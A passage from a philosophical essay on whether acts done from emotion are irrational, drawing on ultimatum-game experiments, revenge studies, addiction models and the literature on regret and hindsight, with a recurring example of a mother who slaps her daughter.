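The differences between the columns are reasonable, because someone who expects to be hungry at half past four next Thursday may well prefer a chocolate bar to an apple and plan for it. The differences between the rows are harder to justify. Being hungry today does not make anybody hungrier next week, yet it raised the share of unhealthy choices by 22 percentage points among people who would be hungry when the snack came and by 16 points among those who would not. People seem to have chosen as if their current hunger would last.

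Read and van Leeuwen then came back with the snacks and let people change their minds. Many who had chosen fruit in advance switched to an unhealthy snack. This is weaker evidence of error than the effect of present hunger on the advance choice. The people who switched may have given in to temptation, or may have found out what they wanted when they saw it. Calling the switch a mistake assumes that the earlier, cooler choice has more authority.

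Hunger is not an emotion, so it is only an inference that anger works the same way. If it does, that would explain a familiar pattern in people who lose their tempers. On Sunday morning Harriet is calm and sincerely resolves never to hit Alice again. The resolution seems easy to keep, so she makes no plan to leave the room when she feels herself getting angry. On Tuesday evening she is furious, and she thinks Alice's defiance will matter for a long time. She misjudges her own future on both days, and her mistake on Sunday helps to cause what she does on Tuesday.

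### What people expect from revenge

A person can also be wrong about what acting on an emotion will do for them. *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, a chapter in a handbook of emotion research, distinguishes the *immediate* emotions people feel while choosing from the *expected* emotions they think an outcome will bring. Even a perfectly calm person should consider expected emotions, because how they will feel is one of the consequences of their choice. But how much this helps depends on how accurately they predict those emotions.

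Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert studied such predictions in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008). Participants played an investment game in which a group did best if everyone contributed money, but each player could make more by contributing nothing and sharing the proceeds. The experimenters controlled one player, who urged everyone to contribute and then did not. Some participants could then pay to reduce this player's earnings, while others could not.

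In experiments by Carlsmith and colleagues, people expected punishing someone to make them feel better, but those who could punish felt worse afterwards than those who couldn't. Those who couldn't punish also thought they would have been happier if they could, even though they were the happier group. The researchers concluded that punishing someone keeps the offender in mind, whereas people who can't punish are more likely to move on. Their later experiments suggested that people don't realize how different punishing someone feels from watching someone else do it.

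The finding shows that people mispredict how revenge will make them feel. It would show that revenge defeats its purpose only if the purpose was to feel better. Some people do take revenge for relief, and for them the error is serious. Others want the cheat to lose the money, or want cheating to be unprofitable, and they may accept an unpleasant half-hour to achieve that. The experiment also involved a brief game with strangers, in which nobody had to deal with the cheat afterwards. A worker who lets a colleague steal the credit for her work may keep thinking about him for years.

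### The ultimatum game

Economists and psychologists have studied costly anger mostly with the ultimatum game, which Koenigs and Tranel's patients played. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced it in 1982. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, part of a sum such as $10. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In the usual version the players are anonymous and play only once, so a responder cannot gain from a reputation for toughness.

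*The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making* (Andrade and Ariely, 2009) reports, in a summary of earlier research, that responders reject around 40 to 60 per cent of offers that give them only 20 to 30 per cent of the money. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

Some researchers treat these rejections as errors. Kirk et al. (2011), for example, take the goal of the task to be maximizing profit and call competing goals and impulses "intrusions". This is a normative assumption that the data cannot establish. When a woman refuses $2.50 because the proposer would keep $7.50, her choice shows that she prefers both of them getting nothing to that division. She may have that preference only for a moment, or she may have thought for years that people should not put up with such treatment.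 One needs evidence about more than one choice to tell which.

Anger seems to be involved when people reject unfair offers. Responders report more anger at offers they find less fair. In a brain-scanning study, Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) found that activity in the anterior insula, an area associated with unpleasant emotion, was stronger when people rejected unfair offers than when they accepted them. These findings are correlations, however, and Volz and Hertwig (2016), in *Emotions and decisions*, warn against inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain area, because the same area can be active in several processes.

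Andrade and Ariely manipulated anger directly. In their experiment, 110 students played in pairs, and before the game the responders watched either a scene in which a man smashes architectural models after an arrogant boss fires him, or a cheerful scene from the comedy *Friends*. Each proposer then had $10 and could offer either $2.50 or $7.50, but responders did not know these were the only options. Nearly all proposers offered $2.50. Among responders who received this offer, 73 per cent of the angry ones and 40 per cent of the happy ones rejected it. Since no responders watched a neutral clip, we can't tell how far anger raised the rejection rate and how far happiness lowered it. But the clips seem to have affected responders' decisions even though they had nothing to do with the offer.

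The responders then looked at neutral pictures for twenty minutes, after which the two groups no longer differed in how angry or happy they said they were. Next, they played as proposers with new partners. The previously angry responders asked to keep an average of $5.80 out of $10, while the previously happy ones asked for $6.50. In a last round they played the dictator game, in which the other player has to accept whatever the proposer gives. The previously angry group again kept less, $7.00 compared with $8.00, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

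Andrade and Ariely suggest that people remembered rejecting the unfair offer, did not realise that the film had influenced them, concluded that they must care about fairness, and then acted accordingly. If so, they inferred their own preferences from their choices and made the same mistake an outside observer would. Someone who watched all three rounds would have seen a fairly steady concern for fairness and would not have guessed that it began with a film clip.

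The evidence for this explanation is inconclusive. Responders who rejected the first offer were more generous later, but fair-minded people would both reject unfair offers and make fair ones, whichever film they had seen. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence, although it rests on only 51 responders. It is also unclear whether the once-angry students made a mistake in the later rounds, since they ended up with less money but treated other people more fairly.

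### Waiting before answering

If rejection is a passing reaction, people should reject less often after a wait. Experimenters have tried this several times, with results that conflict.

*Emotions, Rejections, and Cooling Off in the Ultimatum Game* (Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg, 2001) found no effect on rejections when responders had to wait an hour. *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2011) found that a delay of only about ten minutes raised acceptance of low offers from under 20 per cent to between 60 and 80 per cent. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2015) reports a large internet experiment with a 24-hour delay. Waiting did not reduce rejections when people were dividing cash. When they were dividing tickets in a lottery with several large prizes, they rejected unfair offers less often to begin with, and waiting reduced rejections further.

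The amount at stake explains some of the disagreement. A responder may feel just as insulted by a small share of a large prize as by a small share of a few euros, but on reflection only the share of the large prize is worth accepting despite the insult. Waiting would then change the answer only when the prize is large. But this explanation does not account for Grimm and Mengel's result, which did not depend on a lottery with large prizes. The length of the wait can't explain the disagreement, since the shortest wait had the largest effect. The contrast between cash and lottery tickets was also sharper among people with lower cognitive ability, though it is not clear why.

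Their responders rejected more than 80 per cent of low offers when they had to answer immediately. That is well above the usual rate and left more room for rejections to fall, which may partly explain their result. The number of low offers also matters. Many proposers offer close to half, so in a small experiment few responders may receive an offer low enough to make them angry. Such an experiment could easily miss a real effect, as Bosman and his colleagues may have done.

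How much a wait helps probably also depends on what people do during it. A neutral task seems to let anger fade, as the twenty minutes of pictures did for Andrade and Ariely's students. Someone who spends an hour going over the insult may be just as angry at the end, and the revenge experiment suggests that such brooding affects mood. A person who privately decides before the wait begins may also stick to that decision just to be consistent.

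That makes persistent rejections ambiguous. They may come from a settled preference, anger that has not subsided, or reluctance to back down. A fall in rejections is easier to interpret because it shows that at least some people rank the options differently after a delay, though not that the later ranking is the right one. A responder may lose interest in fairness as the insult fades, or may accept the money out of boredom.

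### What people want when they refuse

In *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser (2005) had people divide $20. In one version of the game, responders could send the proposer a written message along with their decision. Among responders offered $4 or less, 60 per cent refused when they could not send a message, compared with 32 per cent when they could. Apparently, many would rather take the money and tell the proposer what they thought than refuse in silence.

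This suggests that many refusals were a way of expressing anger or disapproval. In the ordinary game, a responder can only accept or refuse, and accepting may seem to mean that the offer was all right. A responder can show disapproval by refusing, but loses $4. Refusal therefore often doesn't mean that the responder wanted the proposer to be poorer, though an observer could discover this only if the responder were offered a cheaper way to complain. Refusing was still rational, though expensive, if the responder wanted to object and had no other way to do it.

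The messages could have worked in other ways. Writing may calm people down even if nobody reads the result, in which case responders wanted relief more than they wanted to be heard. Or a nasty message may itself be a punishment that costs the responder no money. Repeating the experiment but throwing the messages away unread would help separate these possibilities. About a third of the responders still refused when they could write, so for some people writing a message did not replace refusing.

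The *impunity game* tests whether people want to reduce the proposer's earnings. The responder can refuse the offer, but the proposer keeps their share regardless, so refusing harms only the responder and makes the outcome more unequal. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The Private Rejection of Unfair Offers and Emotional Commitment*, found that 30 to 40 per cent of responders still rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar even when the proposer would never learn of the refusal, so these responders were neither punishing anyone nor sending a message. They may have refused because they did not want to be the sort of person who accepts such offers, or because they were too angry to consider the consequences.

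*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023) supports a different conclusion. The researchers recorded responders' brain activity and facial muscle activity as they received fair and unfair offers in both games. Responders rarely refused offers in the impunity game, although they reported being angrier there. If anger made people lash out, they should have refused more often in that game. They seem to have refused mainly when it would cost the proposer something, which looks like a preference about both players' payoffs.

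The two studies disagree about how many people will refuse when it achieves nothing, but in both, fewer people refused when refusing no longer took money from the proposer. Many refusals therefore depend on what they accomplish, as we would expect of a preference. But the preference may not last. A furious person can choose an efficient way to hurt someone and no longer want to hurt them by the next morning. To show that a refusal expresses a settled preference, researchers would need to find that the same person refuses in the same circumstances when calm, and stops refusing when it would serve no purpose. The delay experiments test only the first condition, and the impunity game tests only the second.

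### When the emotion is about the choice

Carry-over is the clearest case of distortion, because one can usually recognise it without deciding what people ought to value. The pens and the mug did not change when the participants watched a film or remembered a disappointment. People also tend to reject this kind of influence. Andrade and Ariely cite Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore (1983), who found that people correct for an irrelevant mood when they notice where it comes from. If Harriet realises that she is shouting about a coat because of her manager, she has no reason left to shout about the coat. By contrast, telling a responder that she is angry because the offer was unfair gives her no reason to discount her anger, since she already knew that and it may be why she refused.

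Zeelenberg, Nelissen and colleagues (2008), in *On emotion specificity in decision making*, explain why integral emotions are harder to dismiss. They argue that an emotion arises when something threatens or serves one of a person's concerns, and that it gives priority to goals connected with that concern. Anger at an unfair offer makes standing up to the proposer a priority. If the responder cares about fair treatment, the anger directs her to something she values. It may still give that value too much weight for a few minutes. To say how much weight is too much, we would need to know how she ranks fairness against money when she is not angry, and whether that ranking should prevail.

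Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, combined eight experiments and found that integral and incidental emotions affected people's perceptions of risk and their intentions differently. Researchers therefore cannot simply use the effects of an incidental emotion to predict those of an integral one, so the film experiments do not show how often anger about the matter at hand leads people to choose badly.

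Volz and Hertwig note that decision researchers have treated emotion both as a source of good judgment and as an obstacle to it. Some researchers attribute the poor life decisions of patients with frontal damage to a lack of emotion, while others blame emotion when healthy people turn down money in the ultimatum game. Volz and Hertwig conclude that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that their rationality depends on how well their influence fits the environment. For example, a student who readily refuses insulting offers may lose a few dollars in an anonymous laboratory game, but the same readiness may serve her very well with a landlord she has to deal with every month.

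## Whether later regret shows that an act was irrational

A student who turned down $2.50 in a temper may say the next morning that it was silly. Harriet may say much the same about the slap, with more distress. Russell relies on such afterthoughts when he writes that people recognise only afterwards that some emotional acts were less than rational. They suggest that an easy way to find out which emotional acts were mistakes is to ask people once they have calmed down.

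### What the test claims

According to the hindsight test, an act done from emotion was irrational if the person judges it irrational once the emotion has passed. The test implies nothing about acts that the person never comes to condemn. People often add the converse, that an act was all right if the person has no regrets about it. The converse needs its own defence, and it is much the weaker claim.

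Judging that an act was irrational also differs from regretting it. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, uses "regret" for an all-things-considered preference not to have done what one did. She points out that people also regret acts they would repeat, because they see that something about the act was bad. A man who has his daughter's dying cat put down may regret it in this weaker sense for years without thinking he made a mistake. According to Lewis's (2025) review of Paddy McQueen's book on regret, McQueen defines it more narrowly, as a painful feeling of self-reproach that includes the thought "I have made a mistake". Only McQueen's kind of regret comes close to the judgment that the hindsight test requires.

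The later judgment might be evidence that the act was irrational all along, or it might be what makes the act irrational. The second version is hard to believe. If Harriet had died in an accident ten minutes after the slap, still furious, she would never have regretted it, but nobody would conclude that this made the slap sensible. Jones's *Regret and Affirmation* (2017) raises two objections to a similar idea, that later events can justify an earlier decision. The first is that an event on Wednesday would have to change what was true of an act on Tuesday. The second applies if we say instead that the decision was justified all along by what was going to happen. People could then be unjustified even though nobody could rationally criticise them at the time, or justified even though anybody could. Both objections also apply to irrationality, so the test is worth defending only as a claim that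 the later judgment is evidence the act was irrational.

### The case for waiting

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith explained why later regret might be good evidence that an act was irrational. People examine their own conduct both before and after they act. Before they act, passion hardly lets them see the matter as an indifferent person would. They may try to take the other party's view, but they get only glimpses of it before their own anger returns. Smith quotes the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche's remark that the passions "all justify themselves" for as long as we feel them. Once the passion has subsided, what mattered so much to them matters almost as little as it always did to everyone else, and they can judge what they did with something like a stranger's fairness. Smith later adds that passions lead a man to break rules that he approves of "in all his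 sober and cool hours".

In her 2003 essay, Jones infers from people's regrets that they aim to act on the reasons they really have. Her premise is that "regret indicates failure to do what one was trying to do". People regret overlooking something they already cared about, as when someone realises too late how they could have helped a friend. They also regret having been moved by a concern that now seems worthless, such as what some man might think of them, or having chosen in ignorance of a value, like the parent who did not appreciate the importance of family until it was too late. If the premise is right, Harriet's regret indicates that she failed to do something she was trying to do when she slapped, and she is the person best placed to judge that.

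Regret can also help to distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. Harriet resolved on Sunday never to hit Alice again, but when she slaps her on Tuesday, she may briefly and sincerely think that Alice deserves it. She is then not acting against her judgment, so on Davidson's definition she isn't weak-willed. The philosopher Richard Holton avoids this result by treating weakness of will as a failure to act on one's intentions when one should not have revised them. Dylan Dodd, in *Weakness of will as intention-violation*, develops the idea differently, using later regret to show which policy a person still held. If Harriet had really given up her policy against hitting, she would have no more reason to reproach herself on Wednesday than a former vegetarian has after eating a steak. Her regret suggests that she had the policy throughout and broke it.

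The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning, or strong emotions that temporarily hinder rational choice. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi thought that when we say people want what is bad for them, we can only mean that what they want conflicts with their own deeper preferences, not with somebody else's values. Nobody can observe true preferences directly, but Harriet comes closer to Harsanyi's conditions on Wednesday evening than she did on Tuesday, because she knows how Alice reacted, has had a day to think, and is no longer furious.

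### Good decisions people regret and bad ones they don't

The first problem is that on Wednesday Harriet knows how things turned out, which she did not know on Tuesday. Suppose that instead of slapping Alice, she had grabbed her arm to stop her running into traffic, and had broken Alice's wrist. Harriet would probably regret not shouting instead. But if a shout would very likely have come too late, grabbing Alice was the right thing to do and the injury was bad luck.

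Psychologists call the tendency to judge a decision by its result "outcome bias". Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, with students who read about medical decisions and gambles. The students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, and also learned the result. They rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the result was good. Students who were asked said that results should not affect such ratings, but results affected them anyway. The students were judging strangers. The bias may well be stronger when people look back on their own acts, because they have a stake in the result and can seldom forget it, though these experiments did not measure that.

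Luck can also make a bad decision look good. Thomas Nagel, reviewing a book on regret for the *London Review of Books*, discusses a broken promise that turns out well because of a plane crash. The luck does not excuse breaking the promise. Likewise, if Daniel is so grateful to Ruth that he puts his savings into her nephew's hopeless restaurant, and a developer then buys the site for three times its value, Daniel will not regret the investment, even though it was foolish.

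Smith explains why people judge better afterwards, but he warns that they often judge badly then too, because they dislike thinking ill of themselves and look away from the facts that would require it. Some even try, in his words, to "irritate afresh our almost forgotten resentments", and so persist in an injustice only because they have already committed it. On Wednesday Harriet may go back over every rude thing Alice has said since Easter until she is as angry as she was on Tuesday, and the slap seems fair again. Because she slapped Alice, she never reaches the calm that the test requires. A dieter who has eaten the cake can protect his opinion of himself by deciding that he was never very serious about the diet. His lack of regret would then make a broken resolution look like a change of mind. This weakens Dodd's use of regret in one direction, since regret may show that a policy was still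 in force, but its absence doesn't show that the person had dropped it.

Regret is an emotion, so the hindsight test uses one emotion to judge another. Like other emotions, regret can be unfitting. A daughter sits with her father in hospital for three days and goes home to sleep when the nurses say he has at least a week. He dies at four in the morning, and she never forgives herself. Yet going home was not a mistake, given what the nurses had told her. Similarly, Huckleberry Finn despises himself after protecting Jim, but this does not show that handing Jim over would have been more rational.

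Regret still has some value as evidence. If anger and sympathy can track reasons, so can regret. But we can tell whether regret is fitting only if we have some idea, apart from the regret, of whether the person made a mistake. Regret also adds little if it and the earlier emotion rest on the same unverified information. In Huck's case, the later emotion is less reliable, because his sympathy came from knowing Jim, while his self-contempt came from what slave owners had taught him.

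Smith's own remedy for self-deception is to follow general rules formed before the act, rather than to rely on hindsight. People form these rules about what to avoid when they are shocked by how others behave and see that everyone around them is shocked too. A man in a furious resentment may think his enemy's death a small return for a slight provocation. If he had never considered such a thing before, he would believe that any impartial spectator would agree with him. He is restrained by a rule he formed earlier, when he saw other people take revenge in quarrels he had no part in. These rules also come from emotion, since Smith holds that people feel detestation before they have any rule to apply. But it is a bystander's emotion, and it is available before the act, when it can still influence what he does. The remedy fails when a whole town is wrong, as in Huck's case, because its members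 will confirm each other in the error.

### The mother who cannot wish her child away

Outcome bias and self-deception are faults that a person might overcome by being honest enough. Love raises a harder problem because it can change a person's later judgment of an act through no fault of their own.

The standard case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child, though she is too young to look after it well. If she waited ten years, she could give a child a much better start, but it would be a different child. Years later she loves her son and cannot wish that she had waited, because then he would not exist. The question is whether her lack of regret is evidence that she chose well.

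R. Jay Wallace made this case central to *The View from Here* (2013) and summarised his view in *Replies*, a later response to his critics. Like most people who have written about the case, he thinks the girl had compelling reasons not to conceive, some moral and some concerning her own good. He also thinks that she cannot later feel what he calls all-in regret. A person with all-in regret is pained by what happened and has a settled preference, which Wallace compares to an intention, to have made things go otherwise if she could. The mother may feel sorrow about her lost schooling, but if she could run time again she would conceive her son. Wallace argues that someone who affirms a thing unconditionally is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist, much as someone who intends an end is committed to the means. On his view, the mother's love for her son therefore commits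 her to affirming the decision that produced him.

Acts done from emotion can have the same structure. Suppose a young man quarrels with his father, quits a good apprenticeship in a rage and takes the first train out of town. On the train he meets the woman he later marries, and they have two daughters. At fifty he cannot wish that he had kept his temper. By the converse of the hindsight test, his rage was sensible. But another apprentice, who left in the same rage and with the same prospects, sat beside a salesman on the train and regretted his rage for ten years.

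Bernard Williams had drawn a bolder conclusion from a story loosely based on the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family for the South Seas. Williams argued that if the painting succeeds, Gauguin cannot fundamentally regret the wrong he did his family, and that this justifies his decision after the fact. Wallace agrees that Gauguin cannot regret it but denies that this justifies the decision, because an attachment that grew out of a decision can make someone unable to regret it even if it was a bad one.

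Harman reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how people reason in advance. One evening she was choosing between a film and work on a paper, saw that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. This seems excellent reasoning. But the girl can reason in exactly the same way:

1. If I conceive now, I will be glad I did.
2. Therefore, I should conceive now.

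Some failures of such reasoning are easy to explain because the person's gladness is unreasonable or misinformed. A drug might make someone delighted with choices that were ruining them, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a pointless expedition had succeeded. The mother, however, loves her son and knows all the facts, so her gladness is neither unreasonable nor misinformed.

Another explanation is that the reasoning recommends both options, because if the girl waits, she will be just as glad of the child she has in her twenties. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong with the reasoning, but not what is wrong. We might equally infer that neither choice would be a mistake, which is false. Asking which choice would make her *more* glad wouldn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and only just copes. A fifth child would make all of them considerably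 worse off. If Mary has the child, she will find it unbearable to think of the child not existing, whereas if she doesn't, she will be mildly satisfied that she made a prudent decision. Love produces stronger feelings than prudence does, so the strength of a later feeling is a poor guide to whether the choice was good.

Harman argues that the girl's reasoning fails because the principle that would justify it, which Harman calls Reflection for Desires, is false. Suppose you reasonably believe that you will later have a certain preference, that it will be reasonable, and that you will then be no worse placed to know or evaluate the facts. Under this principle, you should have that preference now. The parallel principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter does not change, so you can treat a better-informed future self as an expert.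 But what is reasonable to prefer can change, because it can be reasonable to prefer that someone you love exists even though things would have gone better otherwise. The mother now loves someone who did not exist when she was fourteen, so her later preference is reasonable, though it would have been unreasonable then.

In this example the later preference is at least good for the son, who would not have existed otherwise. Harman therefore adds a case without that feature, in which parents decide not to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. Twenty years later, deafness has helped to form their child's character, and they love the child and do not wish the child had become somebody very different. Harman thinks their preference is reasonable even if the implant would have been better for everyone. She assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people dispute, but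 her objection to the principle requires only that the parents had no duty to prefer deafness when they made the decision.

Reasonable preferences can reverse within a few days. In another of Parfit's examples, which Harman uses, a patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday he prefers the Sunday operation. On Sunday morning he wakes up confused, not knowing whether he has already had the Saturday operation, and hopes he has, because then it would be over. If both preferences are reasonable, as Harman thinks, a later preference does not automatically correct an earlier one.

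The hindsight test resembles Reflection for Desires in reverse, since it treats the later self as an expert on the earlier self's choice. These cases refute the test's converse, that an act nobody regrets was rational, but not the test itself. Harman allows that being glad of a choice is usually a reason to think it was right, because people are usually glad of what was in fact better, but this reason no longer holds when the gladness comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

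The original claim, that later condemnation shows an act was irrational, is more defensible, because love in these cases removes regret and does not create it. Harman asks whether there are mirror-image cases, in which someone reasonably regrets a choice that was right and best in every way they should care about. She considers a person who undergoes torture to save their child, but doubts that such a person could reasonably regret it, and leaves the question open. The end of love may produce something close to a mirror image. A woman turns down a post abroad to stay with her husband, and they have nine happy years before the marriage fails. After the divorce she calls her choice idiotic. She may have learned something about him, or she may only have stopped caring about what made the choice worthwhile.

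The mother can judge that she should have waited even though she cannot wish that she had. A review of Wallace's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* stresses that people can be unable to regret an act and still believe that it was unjustified when they did it. She can sincerely say that a girl in that position should not have a baby, and she may say so forcefully to her own teenage daughter. *Can We Intend the Past*, a reply to Wallace, suggests that the two attitudes are compatible because we no longer view the past as a matter of choice when we affirm or regret it. Jones goes further than Wallace and doubts that the mother's love commits her to affirming the decision at all. She argues that people can take joy in someone's existence while judging its causes impartially or remaining ambivalent about them, and that the person they love has no cause for complaint. This seems right,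 and it means that love is a much greater problem for a test based on whether the mother wishes she had acted differently than for one based on whether her decision was sensible given what she knew.

### Why the calm self should decide

Even an honest and impartial verdict on a decision is made by a person in one state about what she did in another. Harriet approves of the slap when she is angry but condemns it when she is calm. Under the hindsight test, her calm judgment prevails, apparently because she is calm and because that judgment comes later. The order cannot matter much, since she will probably be angry again soon.

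Economists have tried to justify the preference for calm with models of addiction. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) assumes that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and that they understand this and take steps to manage it. In the model, a person begins each period in a cold mode and chooses an activity, such as going to a party, staying at home or entering rehabilitation, that affects how many cues they will meet. A cue may then put them into a hot mode, in which they take the drug whatever their preferences are. Greater past use makes this more likely. If they stay in the cold mode, they weigh the consequences and choose rationally.

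A simplified calculation shows how someone in the cold mode would reason. Let *p* be the probability that a cue triggers the hot mode, and suppose that the person intends to abstain. The expected value of the evening is then:

*p* × (value of using) + (1 − *p*) × (value of abstaining)

If using is much worse than abstaining, it is worth giving something up to reduce *p*. Suppose Harriet loses her temper and slaps her child on three out of ten evenings when she supervises homework after a late shift. If she counts a slap as a loss of 100, her expected loss is 30 per evening, so she should hand the homework over to her sister if she counts that as a loss of less than 30. An addict who stays away from parties and a mother who calls in her sister both give evidence of what they want *before* the act. That evidence has some advantages over regret, because neither the outcome nor an attachment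 that grew out of the act can have influenced it. But the hunger experiment showed that calm people misjudge their later states, so someone who takes no precautions may still want very much to avoid the lapse.

The model discounts what people do in the hot mode and measures their welfare by their cold choices. In an earlier draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (2002), Bernheim and Rangel explain that cues affect how the brain represents the decision but leave the underlying preferences unchanged. There is then only one set of preferences to respect, and the cold mode reveals it. In *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), they write that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a cue-triggered mistake, and they appeal to neuroscience to tell the two apart. Their argument depends mostly on that appeal, because without independent evidence that something has gone wrong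 in the hot mode, the decision to ignore it would be a normative assumption. Evidence that drugs disrupt decisions in a particular way does not show that anger does, let alone grief or love.

Strong feeling doesn't always bring out the worse self either. In a model by Pennesi, a cue also arouses a hot self and gives it more influence over the choice, but the cue in the example is a photograph of a starving child, and it arouses the more altruistic self. Someone who gives £200 after seeing the picture may think a week later that the money should have gone on new tyres. By the hindsight test, the gift would then be irrational, but it is at least as likely that the donor saw the child's hunger roughly as it was, and that it now seems unimportant because the donor hasn't thought about it for a week.

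Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a more general criticism in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that much behavioural economics treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell, and tries to strip away the errors to find out what the inner agent wants. They discuss the familiar case of a cafeteria where customers choose cake if it comes first on the counter and fruit if the fruit comes first. Economists who call one of these choices an error assume that the customer truly prefers one of the desserts. But even a customer with perfect information, attention and self-control may find cake more tempting in one arrangement than in the other. Nothing in those abilities determines whether cake is better than fruit, so the customer need not have a settled preference between them.

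The criticism also applies to Harsanyi's definition. "The state of mind most conducive to rational choice" identifies a definite set of preferences only if we already know which choices are rational. Arneson's requirement of a calm mood has the same weakness.

People can still make mistakes. Someone who takes the sugar-free cake by accident has made one, and we can say so without assuming that there is a perfect reasoner inside them. We can criticise the slap in the same way, because Harriet cared about Alice even while anger made her overlook Alice's pain. Harriet's judgement when calm deserves weight because she then considers the pain as well as the defiance, and calm is useful to the extent that it helps her notice more.

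Emotion sometimes helps people see what matters to them. A man calmly decides to skip a visit to his dying mother for a conference, but at her bedside he understands what he nearly missed. In grief, people may realise how much they relied on a friend they had thought of as merely good company. Someone in excellent health may sincerely consider a one-in-fifty chance of going blind a minor matter until a doctor tells them they face it. Fear may then make them exaggerate the risk, but before the news they had hardly imagined blindness at all. Once these people are calm again, they may see the tears or the cancelled conference as an overreaction.

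### A stricter test

Most of these difficulties suggest conditions that we could add. Later condemnation would be good evidence that an emotional act was irrational if it met all four of the following:

- The person condemns the decision, given what they knew or could easily have found out, and would condemn it even if it had turned out well.
- The verdict is stable. They reach it on different days and in different moods, including moods in which they can still feel the force of the original emotion.
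- It is informed, so that they remember what provoked them and what alternatives they had.
- The act did not itself produce the verdict, by creating or destroying an attachment, by provoking guilt out of proportion to the fault, or by giving them a reason to defend themselves.

Harriet's verdict on the slap could meet these conditions fairly easily. She would condemn it even if Alice had done her homework immediately afterwards. She thinks the same a month later, including on evenings when Alice is being impossible. She remembers the provocation well and does not play it down. She already held this view on Sunday, before the slap could have influenced it. The daughter's regret about going home from the hospital fails the first condition, because she would have thought nothing of leaving if her father had lived until the weekend. The donor's later view probably fails the second, because another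 look at the photograph would bring back the earlier one.

The conditions are hard to meet, and few people could say with confidence how they would have felt if things had turned out otherwise. Even a verdict that meets all of them depends on the person's own standards. Huck could condemn himself for protecting Jim every day of the year, with full information and regardless of the outcome. A mother who believes in slapping will never condemn it, however badly it serves her and her child. Harsanyi saw that calm and careful thought does not necessarily improve a person's values. He proposed excluding sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the calculation of social welfare, even when they are part of someone's true preferences.

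The fourth condition also has a drawback, because it excludes verdicts that an act produced, and people can learn some things only through the act itself. A father takes six months' leave on a tender impulse, against his own judgment about his career, and comes to love the long days with his baby. His approval of the decision grew out of the attachment that the leave created, so Harman would not accept it as evidence that he chose well. Yet he may also have discovered, as Jones's regretful parent did too late, that family mattered more than he had thought. Learning that something was valuable all along can feel the same as coming to value it because one now has it. Emily, who understood only after leaving chemistry why it had never suited her, could at least point to the restlessness she had felt before she left, but the father may have no such earlier sign.

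## Whether anger differs in kind from love and gratitude

The father who took six months' leave acted on tenderness, and Harriet slapped Alice in anger, but none of the tests of rationality so far depends on which emotion a person acted on. Russell's examples suggest sorting such acts by emotion instead, with love and gratitude as part of a person's preferences and anger as interference with them. This would be simpler, because it is usually easier to tell that somebody is angry than whether their anger responds to what matters.

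### Gratitude and resentment

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson asked whether people could go on holding each other responsible if all their actions had prior causes. He began with what he called reactive attitudes, the emotions people feel in response to others' good will, ill will or indifference toward them. His examples include gratitude, resentment, forgiveness, love and hurt feelings. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives you reason for resentment. Gratitude also depends on the other person's motives. Suppose Ruth drove Daniel to his hospital appointments, and he learns that she did it only because drivers who brought a patient could park there free and her office was across the road. He got there just as punctually, but he has much less to be grateful for.

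Gratitude and resentment therefore seem to express the same concern. Daniel wants people to treat him with some regard, so he is grateful when Ruth shows him more of it than he could have demanded, and resentful when a receptionist mocks his limp. It is hard to imagine someone who cares a great deal about receiving good will but does not mind contempt at all. If gratitude can be part of Daniel's wish to repay Ruth, resentment can be part of his wish for an apology, and that wish may last just as long.

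Gratitude makes him want something good for another person, and resentment makes him want something bad. That difference matters morally, but a wish to see someone suffer is still a wish, and Russell's own caring factor can be negative.

A better reply is that the wishes that come with anger are conditional. If the receptionist turns out to have been laughing at something on the radio, Daniel no longer wants an apology. A mother's wish for her child to do well doesn't lapse like this, and Frankfurt thought it would survive the discovery that the child was wicked. Anger does differ from parental love in this way, but the wishes that come with gratitude are conditional too. Daniel's wish to repay Ruth shrinks when he hears about the parking. So anyone who excludes anger from a person's preferences because its wishes are conditional has to exclude gratitude as well.

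Strawson also distinguished two ways of excusing an injury. Some excuses, such as "he didn't know", show that the act did not come from ill will. Others, such as "she wasn't herself" or "she has been under great strain", concern the state of the person who acted. An aunt might tell Alice that her mother, Harriet, wasn't herself. People seldom say this about a kindness, although Harriet arguably wasn't herself when she promised Alice a pony either.

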